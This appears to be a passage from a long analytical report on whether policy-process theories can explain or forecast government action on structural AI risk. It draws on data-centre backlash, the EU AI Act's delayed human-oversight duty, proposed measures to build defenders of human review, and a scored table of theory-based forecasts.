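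The backlash is partly a reaction to the policies that helped the industry grow, as well as to the data centers themselves. In April, two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a requirement for public approval of tax increment districts worth over $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). These districts subsidize a development by using its future property tax to pay for its roads, pipes and other costs. A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, collected the signatures to put the question on the ballot.

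In Utah, a state body that can override county zoning approved early plans for Stratos, an AI campus that would draw up to 9 gigawatts. Its chair, state Senate president Stuart Adams, lost his Republican primary in June, and two county commissioners who had supported the project also lost. Elsewhere, electricity customers became the aggrieved group. Gas and electric utilities sought or won more than $34 billion in rate increases in the first three quarters of 2025, over twice as much as a year earlier, according to *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. Analysts also attributed the increases to grid repairs and protection against extreme weather, so customers may have blamed data centres too much.

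These events fit Jacobs and Weaver's account fairly well. Residents suffered unexpected losses and organised against them. Politicians then campaigned on those losses, as when Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Caps of 25 megawatts also gave towns an alternative to a full ban on data centres.

But the backlash has barely slowed construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review notes that new limits could let the owners of existing data centres charge higher rents by reducing competition. Those owners could end up defending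 the limits, since a cap on new buildings would not reduce the use of old ones.

### Does the anger reach reliance on AI?

Opposition to data centres mostly does not come from concern about dependence on AI. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report on their August 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, about 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Another 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. The only answer of this last kind that the researchers quote is a call for AI to be "proven safe", which is a different concern from dependence, so fewer than 13 percent may have had dependence in mind.

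CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters also opposed data centres near them. This does not show that one opinion caused the other, and people can distrust AI for many reasons. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their livelihoods to AI. His group campaigns on AI risk, so he has an interest in promoting that interpretation.

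Alex Roark, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, gave an explanation closer to structural risk when he told Broadband Breakfast that voters object to a few people gaining so much influence over their lives, and that many data centres arrived under non-disclosure agreements with no community input. The same complaint could apply to a city that buys software to decide housing applications without telling residents. Groups that formed to fight a data centre already know how to gather signatures and read a council's contracts. Campaigners could ask them to support a public hearing before their city uses AI to run a service. That would be easier to agree to than opposing automation in general, and the groups' response would show whether they care about anything beyond land and electricity.

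### Europe's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Suppliers must build these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too readily, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

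These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. That year the EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

Few of the duty's defenders stood to lose anything they already had. More than 120 civil society groups and unions signed a letter against the Omnibus in November 2025, but nobody had yet used the duty to overturn a refused loan or keep a job. By contrast, pensioners who wrote to Congress in 1981 were defending a payment they received every month. The heads of more than 40 European companies, who in July 2025 had asked for a two-year pause, could point to specific costs.

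The missing standards may have been enough to cause the delay, whoever defended the duty. But the EU's Omnibus also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which suggests that identifiable victims mattered too. Legislators could name victims of that harm, whereas people rejected by a hiring system may never learn that it rejected them.

The order in which the AI Act took effect did not help it gain defenders, because most protections for citizens were to come last. The EU's data protection law has better-placed defenders. It requires many organisations to appoint data protection officers, who now have professional associations and a reason to resist its repeal. The delay gives unions and national regulators until December 2027 to train people for similar roles in AI oversight, if someone funds the training.

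### Measures that would create defenders

| Measure | Who would defend it | How they would notice its removal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to a human decision | People who won a reversal, advice charities, lawyers | They could no longer appeal | Most people appeal once at most |
| Protected posts for reviewers | Reviewers and their unions | They would lose their jobs | Staff may defend the posts even if the reviews are poor |
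| Bargaining over automation | Union members | Their contract would lapse | Covers few workers |
| An override button in every system | Almost nobody | They probably would not | Users can ignore it |
| Public register of automated decisions | Journalists, auditors, campaigners | The updates would stop | Few people read it |
| State income funded by AI revenue | Every recipient | The payment would stop | Recipients may also defend the AI revenue |

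A right to a human decision and protected posts for reviewers would work better together than apart. Applicants benefit from the right only occasionally, so they are hard to organise, whereas reviewers have a permanent interest in keeping it and a union. A government could pay the reviewers from a fee on its own AI contracts, so that spending on review rose as agencies automated more. But the reviewers' wages would then depend on continued automation, so they might resist a proposal to stop using AI altogether.

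A state income would attract by far the most defenders, but they might oppose limits on AI. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money since 1982. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. People who received a similar payment from AI revenue would have a reason to oppose any limit that reduced it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens would come to depend on the state, but they could also come to depend on the AI industry's growth.

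Weak measures can make stronger ones harder to win. Campbell argued that Medicare and Medicaid, which cover older and poorer Americans, reduced the pressure for universal health insurance. A right to human review with no limit on reviewers' caseloads might likewise satisfy the public without returning real control to people. Legislators can make a stronger right easier to defend by letting people use it immediately. Congress did something similar when it scheduled the popular provisions of the 2010 Affordable Care Act to take effect before the unpopular ones.

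### Do lessons from pensions apply to AI?

Most research on how policies change citizens is about pensions, welfare and health care. Nobody has shown that a right to a human decision would make people more active in politics. Pension recipients get a payment every month and know the amount, whereas someone who benefits from a right to a human decision may need it only once in ten years.

Even social programmes often fail to create supporters. In *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, Galvin and Thurston argue that policies do not automatically produce the conditions that protect them, and that some fail to take hold at all. Lawrence Jacobs and Mettler studied the Affordable Care Act in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* and found that policy feedback is not universal and that other influences can offset it. Republicans campaigned for years to repeal the act and nearly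 succeeded in 2017, seven years after it passed.

Research on technology supports only part of the argument. The EU's early support for biofuels built a coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups, but some members turned against it as evidence grew of its effects on food prices and land use, and the EU reduced its support. In the United States, electric utilities and fossil fuel companies fought state clean energy laws harder once they realised what the laws would cost them. In both cases, organised groups responded to visible gains and losses. We can therefore be fairly confident that AI suppliers and their customers will defend favourable policies, but less confident that ordinary citizens will defend human review.

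A government could test the weaker claim cheaply by introducing a right to review in some regions a year or two before others. Researchers could then compare how many people in the two groups of regions complained, contacted their representatives or objected when officials proposed to cut reviewers. Researchers who compared states that expanded Medicaid with states that did not in the same way found modest increases in voting, some of which did not last.

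## Can these theories predict anything useful about action on structural AI risk?

Policy process theories cannot be used to predict which bill will pass or when, as the founders of one of the best-known theories openly acknowledge. This limits their use to, for example, a foundation with money for only one campaign on AI dependence. Several of the theories do give some guidance on what kind of measure is likely to pass. Even that guidance could be weaker for AI, which changes faster than the policies these scholars studied and may reduce the influence of the people whose behaviour they describe.

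### Explanations, patterns and forecasts

Scholars can use a theory to explain a past change, to predict a pattern across many cases, or to forecast a single decision. An explanation only has to fit known facts, whereas the data may contradict a predicted pattern. A forecaster has to name the decision and the date before anybody knows the result.

The founders of punctuated equilibrium theory claim to predict the overall pattern of policy change. *Policy Punctuations*, a draft book chapter, calls predicting particular events "probably a fool's errand", at least for now. It recommends studying how often large changes occur, partly because scholars have no agreed standard for how big a change must be to count as major. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise say that accurate prediction is possible only for the system of government as a whole. They expect a burst of change to be under way somewhere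 almost all the time, and add that forecasts of little change will be accurate until a burst occurs.

When major policy change is rare, a good forecasting record is easy to achieve but not very useful. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy has a 5 percent chance of major change each year. Somebody who always forecasts no change will be right in 19 years out of 20, on average, but will miss every major change, which is what matters to an advocate.

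Even the pattern has more than one possible cause. *Policy Punctuations* lists three processes that produce fat-tailed distributions of change:

- **Cascades**, in which people copy one another and a small change sets off larger ones.
- **Friction**, in which institutional resistance gives way suddenly.
- **Sieves**, in which officials reject one option after another under tightening constraints, until they reach one far from where they started.

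The chapter explicitly leaves open how far the three overlap. This matters to advocates because friction is a reason to look for easier procedures, while cascades are a reason to recruit legislators whom others copy.

Shockley's *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (2017) argues that punctuated equilibrium theory describes how policy changes without explaining why. He bases this on the theory's origin in palaeontology, where Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge used it to describe the fossil record and did not address the mechanisms of evolution. The parallel is imperfect, since the political scientists do offer causes, such as limited attention. Shockley is more convincing when he says that policy entrepreneurs have little causal role in the theory, which therefore gives poor guidance on whom to hire or fund.

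The statistical evidence is also less secure than it looks. According to a summary of *Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking*, the usual test assumes that the pressures on government vary by the same amount in every period, but survey data show that they do not. Suppose pressure follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1 in half of all years and 3 in the other half. A government that responded in exact proportion to that pressure would never underreact or overreact, yet its policy changes would have a kurtosis of 4.9, well above the bell curve's 3.

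Some apparent bursts of policy change are only procedural reclassifications. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* describes a British study by Peter John and Shaun Bevan, who sorted large changes into those that attracted much attention, those that attracted little, and procedural reclassifications. They thought some of the procedural cases should be removed from the data. AI budgets are prone to this error because an agency can relabel an old data project as AI and appear to have launched a new policy.

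In *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (2015), Hegelich, Fraune and Knollmann used the attention that Congress and the president paid to nuclear energy to predict specific shifts in the US nuclear research budget, which they call a proof of concept. Their work suggests that the theory's founders may have given up on specific forecasts too early, at least where a long budget series and good records of attention exist. Neither exists for dependence on AI. Forecasting future budgets would be a more demanding test.

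Of the other theories, Berry and Berry's diffusion method comes closest to forecasting a particular decision. The advocacy coalition framework offers conditional hypotheses about, for example, when opponents will learn from each other. Kingdon's multiple streams theory mainly helps explain decisions.

### Loose concepts and the case for practical lessons

Critics of multiple streams say that its popularity hides weak research. A contributor to *Diagnosing and assessing public policies*, a page on the Policy & Politics blog, argues that the theory's flexible metaphor of streams and windows is a weakness. The contributor says most scholars describe the theory superficially, ignore its recent development and struggle to apply its concepts systematically. *A River Runs Through It*, a 2016 review by Michael Jones and colleagues, examined 311 applications from 2000 to 2013 and also found that researchers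 used the concepts inconsistently. The hundreds of studies therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

Choosing successful cases makes this worse, as in the advocacy coalition reviews and Jacobson and colleagues' study of state AI laws. A researcher who studies only enacted laws will find a skilful sponsor behind most of them, but may miss equally skilful sponsors whose bills failed.

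Punctuated equilibrium began as a theory of policy subsystems and now covers almost any organisation that handles information. Baumgartner and colleagues admit that it became "somewhat more vague" as it became more general, and that it now resembles a framework more than a theory. They consider this loss minor compared with the research it has inspired. That may be fair for scholars looking for new questions, but the vagueness is a bigger problem for an advocate who needs an answer.

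In *Practical lessons from policy theories*, Weible and Cairney (2018) answered such doubts by challenging scholars in their own field to explain their findings to people outside it. The article introduces reviews of eight theories. They wrote that researchers can proceed with confidence if the translation succeeds, but should reconsider the state of the field if it fails. In a companion piece, *Introduction to the 2018 special issue on Practical Lessons from Policy Theories*, they conceded that the field is vast and uncoordinated and that its jargon confuses even other scholars.

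Translating a theory into plain language is a good way to check whether it contains a definite claim, but not whether that claim is true. For example, "Have your proposal ready before the crisis" is easy to understand, but it might still be bad advice if most prepared proposals also fail.

The defence is stronger if the theories are meant to improve choices and institutions. Policy & Politics' *Practical Lessons from Policy Theories* (2017) suggests that reformers can learn how governments could process information better and how to design institutions that encourage cooperation. Neither use requires a forecast. Engineers likewise design buildings to survive earthquakes whose dates they cannot predict, but they know roughly how often strong earthquakes strike each region, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI legislation.

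Later work is more cautious about how widely the lessons apply. *The Politics of Policy Design* (Cairney, 2021) describes a major disconnect between the theory and practice of policy design, and draws lessons from energy, global public health and inequality. A model bill on human review would face the same problem if its writers assumed that one central government controlled every step from drafting to enforcement.

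### One European law, several explanations

Readers can compare explanations of a single case, the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended purpose. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and had no single purpose, so legislators had to decide what to do about general-purpose models.

*The Politics of Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Governance Reform in the European Union* (Ronit Justo-Hanani, 2022) tested three explanations for the EU's digital reforms since 2017: economic competition, the structure of EU institutions and the preferences of domestic actors. It found that all three worked together, according to *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025).

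Wang's undergraduate thesis at Peking University examines a later reversal in the EU's draft rules for general-purpose models. Until June 2023, legislators resisted heavy lobbying from Google, Microsoft and other multinationals and made the rules stricter. The provisional deal of December 2023 then relaxed many of them and kept the heavier duties only for a few high-impact models. Wang used process tracing to reconstruct the sequence from drafts, company position papers and records of lobbying meetings, and compared how well rival explanations fitted it.

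He credits smaller European firms, especially France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. They had better access to their own governments, officials trusted their technical information more, and their case matched the EU's wish for technological independence. France, Germany and Italy adopted their position, which moved the argument from individual companies to member states.

The timing supports this account, since the rules changed only after these firms and governments became active, but it does not show that the firms persuaded the governments. French ministers already wanted a national AI champion, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The firms may have supplied arguments for a position that ministers already preferred. Wang also studied only one case and knew its outcome before he chose his explanations.

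Other theories can explain the same outcome. Scholars of venue shopping would say that the industry lost in the European Parliament and won through national governments. A follower of the advocacy coalition framework would say that the Act's supporters kept its core, a binding law based on risk, and gave up secondary points. But the framework did not establish in advance whether strict rules for general-purpose models were a core belief, and anyone who had classed them as one in June 2023 would have predicted the wrong result.

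Regine Paul studied the drivers of the EU's AI Act using policy documents and interviews with Commission and other experts (University of Bergen, *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*). She argues that the language of risk helped the Commission build a competitive European market for AI. If she is right, retreating from strict rules when they seemed to threaten European firms was consistent with the original aim.

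These explanations, based on economic competition, institutions and domestic preferences, can account for the EU's later deregulatory shift as easily as for the reforms it weakened. Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, warned in May 2025 that this shift threatened the EU's democratic oversight and its credibility as a setter of norms. To forecast the direction of policy, a researcher would need to say beforehand how strong each pressure must be to outweigh the others.

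### Scoring the theories against events

Few people wrote down what these theories implied for AI in early 2023, so most of the implications in the table are reconstructions, made in hindsight from the theories' general claims. The exception is the last row, an expectation that Perry and Uuk published in 2019.

| Theory | What it implied in early 2023 | What happened by early December 2026 | Score |
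|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuated equilibrium, on calm | Congress would change little for years | It passed a narrow law on sexual deepfakes in 2025, but no broad AI law | Hit |
| Punctuated equilibrium, on bursts | A large change would eventually follow | The hacking incidents led to a voluntary accord | Untestable without a deadline |
| Advocacy coalitions | Sponsors would give up details before their core aim | Scott Wiener dropped audits and kept public safety plans | Hit, on one case |
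| Causal stories | Harms with visible victims would win laws first | Laws covered sexual images and children's chatbots, while limits on delegation stalled | Hit |
| Epistemic communities | Uncertain officials would turn to experts | Governor Newsom did, while the White House dealt mainly with companies | Untestable, since no set amount of influence counts |
| Venue shopping | Each side would leave institutions where it was losing | Safety advocates went to the states, and companies asked Congress to override them | Hit |
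| Multiple streams | A ready proposal would pass when a window opened | The FRONTIER Act was ready in July 2026 but had not passed | Untestable, since the window may still be open |
| Policy diffusion, on neighbours | States would copy the states next to them | New York and Illinois followed California, which borders neither | Miss |
| Policy feedback | Early support for AI would create defenders | Data centre subsidies created defenders and also strong opponents | Untestable, since the theory allows both |
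| Perry and Uuk | AI safety standards would mostly concern regulators, experts and business | Actors, members of Congress and voters joined in | Miss, though arguable |

Of the theories' ten claims, four were right, two were wrong and four can't be tested. Some of the correct ones are weak evidence for the theories, since anyone could have forecast inaction in Congress without a theory. The causal stories result is more informative because it indicates which harms would lead to laws. But SB 53 is an exception, since it covers catastrophes that have not yet harmed anyone.

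Other scorers could reach different totals. In early 2023, a reader of Baumgartner and Jones might have taken the excitement over ChatGPT as the start of a burst of policy change, and then counted the EU's 2024 law as a hit. Whether Perry and Uuk's prediction counts as a miss also depends on whether one trusts the polls that showed wide concern about AI or Buchanan's, in which that concern hardly affected votes.

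Diffusion theory is easy to revise after its failed prediction, because later scholars already consider factors other than geography. But revising the theory after each failure would make it untestable too, unless its supporters commit to the new version before the next round of laws.

### Seven forecasts that could fail

The forecasts below turn each theory's claim into something a journalist or researcher could check. The probabilities are rough judgements and do not come from the theories.

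| Forecast | Theory behind it | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027, more US states will pass laws on chatbots and children than laws giving people human review of private firms' automated decisions | Causal stories | 90% |
| By 2 December 2027, the EU will have postponed or narrowed its human-oversight duty for high-risk systems again | Policy feedback | 40% |
| In 2027 and 2028, at least three US states without a public register of their agencies' automated decision systems will pass a law requiring one | Policy diffusion | 65% |
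| By 31 December 2028, Congress will not have passed a law limiting which decisions private employers may leave to AI | Institutional friction | 95% |
| If Congress passes binding safety duties for AI developers by 31 December 2028, most of the text will come from bills introduced before 2027 | Multiple streams | 75% |
| By 31 December 2028, no national statistics office will publish a yearly figure for decisions that organisations leave to AI without human review | Epistemic communities | 85% |
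| Yearly changes in the number of state AI laws from 2023 to 2030 will have a higher kurtosis than random passage at the same average rates would produce | Punctuated equilibrium | 80% |

The EU forecast is the only one below 50 percent, because the missing technical standards may be ready by then. If the duty survives intact, that would be mild evidence against policy feedback theory and good news for people worried about dependence.

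The last forecast compares laws with chance for a reason. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the abruptness of laws, compared with bills, to friction, but rare events look abrupt anyway. Suppose a state passes laws at random, at an average of λ a year. The change from one year to the next then has a kurtosis of

3 + 1/(2λ)

In 2025, states averaged roughly 20 AI bills and two adopted measures each. Chance alone would produce a kurtosis of about 3.03 for the bills and 3.25 for the measures, so only kurtosis above these values would count as evidence of friction. Researchers would also have to allow for lasting differences between states, because combining busy and inactive legislatures raises kurtosis.

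Forecasters can grade such predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Seven forecasts are too few to judge a theory, and several of these depend on the same Congress.

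A better experiment would teach the theories to one of two groups of forecasters, then ask both groups the same hundred questions about AI policy. If both scored equally well, the theories would have added nothing to ordinary political knowledge. The questions should include bills that failed, since every theory looks good when tested only on successful cases.

### When the problem moves faster than the law

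Most evidence for these theories comes from policy areas that change slowly. The federal budget series covers more than half a century, and Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith advised studying policy over a decade or more. ChatGPT came out only about four years ago, so AI policy since then covers a shorter period than several of these theories require.

Delay also does more damage when a problem grows quickly. If a government takes two years to legislate, dependence on AI that grows by one unit a year will be two units larger by the end, while dependence that grows by three units a year will be six units larger. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are now due to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. A theory could correctly predict that such a law would pass without predicting whether it would still fit the technology.

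The speed of AI development affects some theories more than others. Claims about veto points should hold up reasonably well, because elections, budgets and committee sessions follow the same schedules whatever AI companies release. Claims about policy learning are more vulnerable. A state that waits three years to see how a neighbour's oversight rule works may be studying a rule for software that nobody uses any more. Fast-moving policy may therefore spread more by imitation, as SB 53 seems to have done.

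Governments can sometimes move quickly. The EU reversed its position on general-purpose models in about six months, and California went from a veto to a narrower law in a year. But both changes made the proposed rules lighter, so they are not good evidence that governments could impose costly limits on private employers as quickly. Those limits would have many more opponents.

AI could also speed up government by reducing part of the friction. Software that summarises evidence and drafts bills would make it easier to notice a problem and devise a solution, but it would not lower the number of votes needed to end a filibuster. It could even make legislators' attention scarcer, if every interest group could send each committee a polished bill and a hundred pages of analysis.

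### If people lose influence over policy

All these theories assume that politics depends on people taking part. Coalitions recruit supporters, policy entrepreneurs persuade colleagues, and pensioners vote. If this participation came to have less influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the theories would become less accurate just as the problem became serious.

There is already evidence that machines can imitate participation:

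- In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal internet neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student who supported the rules submitted over 7 million with automated software.
- In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid. They made up more than half of all the comments the federal website received. People he tested could not reliably tell them from human ones, and he then withdrew them.
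- In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to state legislators, some written by students and some by the language model GPT-3. Legislators replied to the AI messages less often, but the gap was under two percentage points.
- In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it.

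None of these cases shows that people have lost control of policy. The fake comments in 2017 did not require advanced AI, and the commission's majority had favoured repeal from the start. In Porto Alegre, human councillors chose the subject and voted. The cases do show that a large number of letters has become a weaker sign of public concern. Officials who respond by ignoring mass comments would also ignore the real people who wrote some of them, and might rely more on lobbyists they know.

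Wang describes a 2024 article on generative AI in which Shaleen Khanal and colleagues add a technology stream to Kingdon's three. They argue that large technology firms use their technical lead to influence which problems people notice, which solutions officials consider and how politicians decide. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but it still assumes that people run the companies, and its predictions resemble ordinary claims about corporate power.

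Shared AI tools could also change how policy bursts happen. *Policy Punctuations* suggests that copying spreads less far when groups are only loosely connected, as Democrats and Republicans in Congress are. If most offices used the same few models to summarise bills and rank the day's news, their attention might shift together more often. No study appears to have measured this, but researchers could compare the timing of statements from offices that do and do not use such tools.

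These theories might be most useful as a baseline for detecting whether AI is weakening people's influence on policy. Wlezien's thermostat model estimates how strongly public spending follows public opinion. Researchers could repeat the estimate every few years across many policy areas and look for a lasting decline. Party polarisation or court rulings could also cause a decline, so the useful comparison would be between agencies that had automated most of their decisions and similar agencies that had not.
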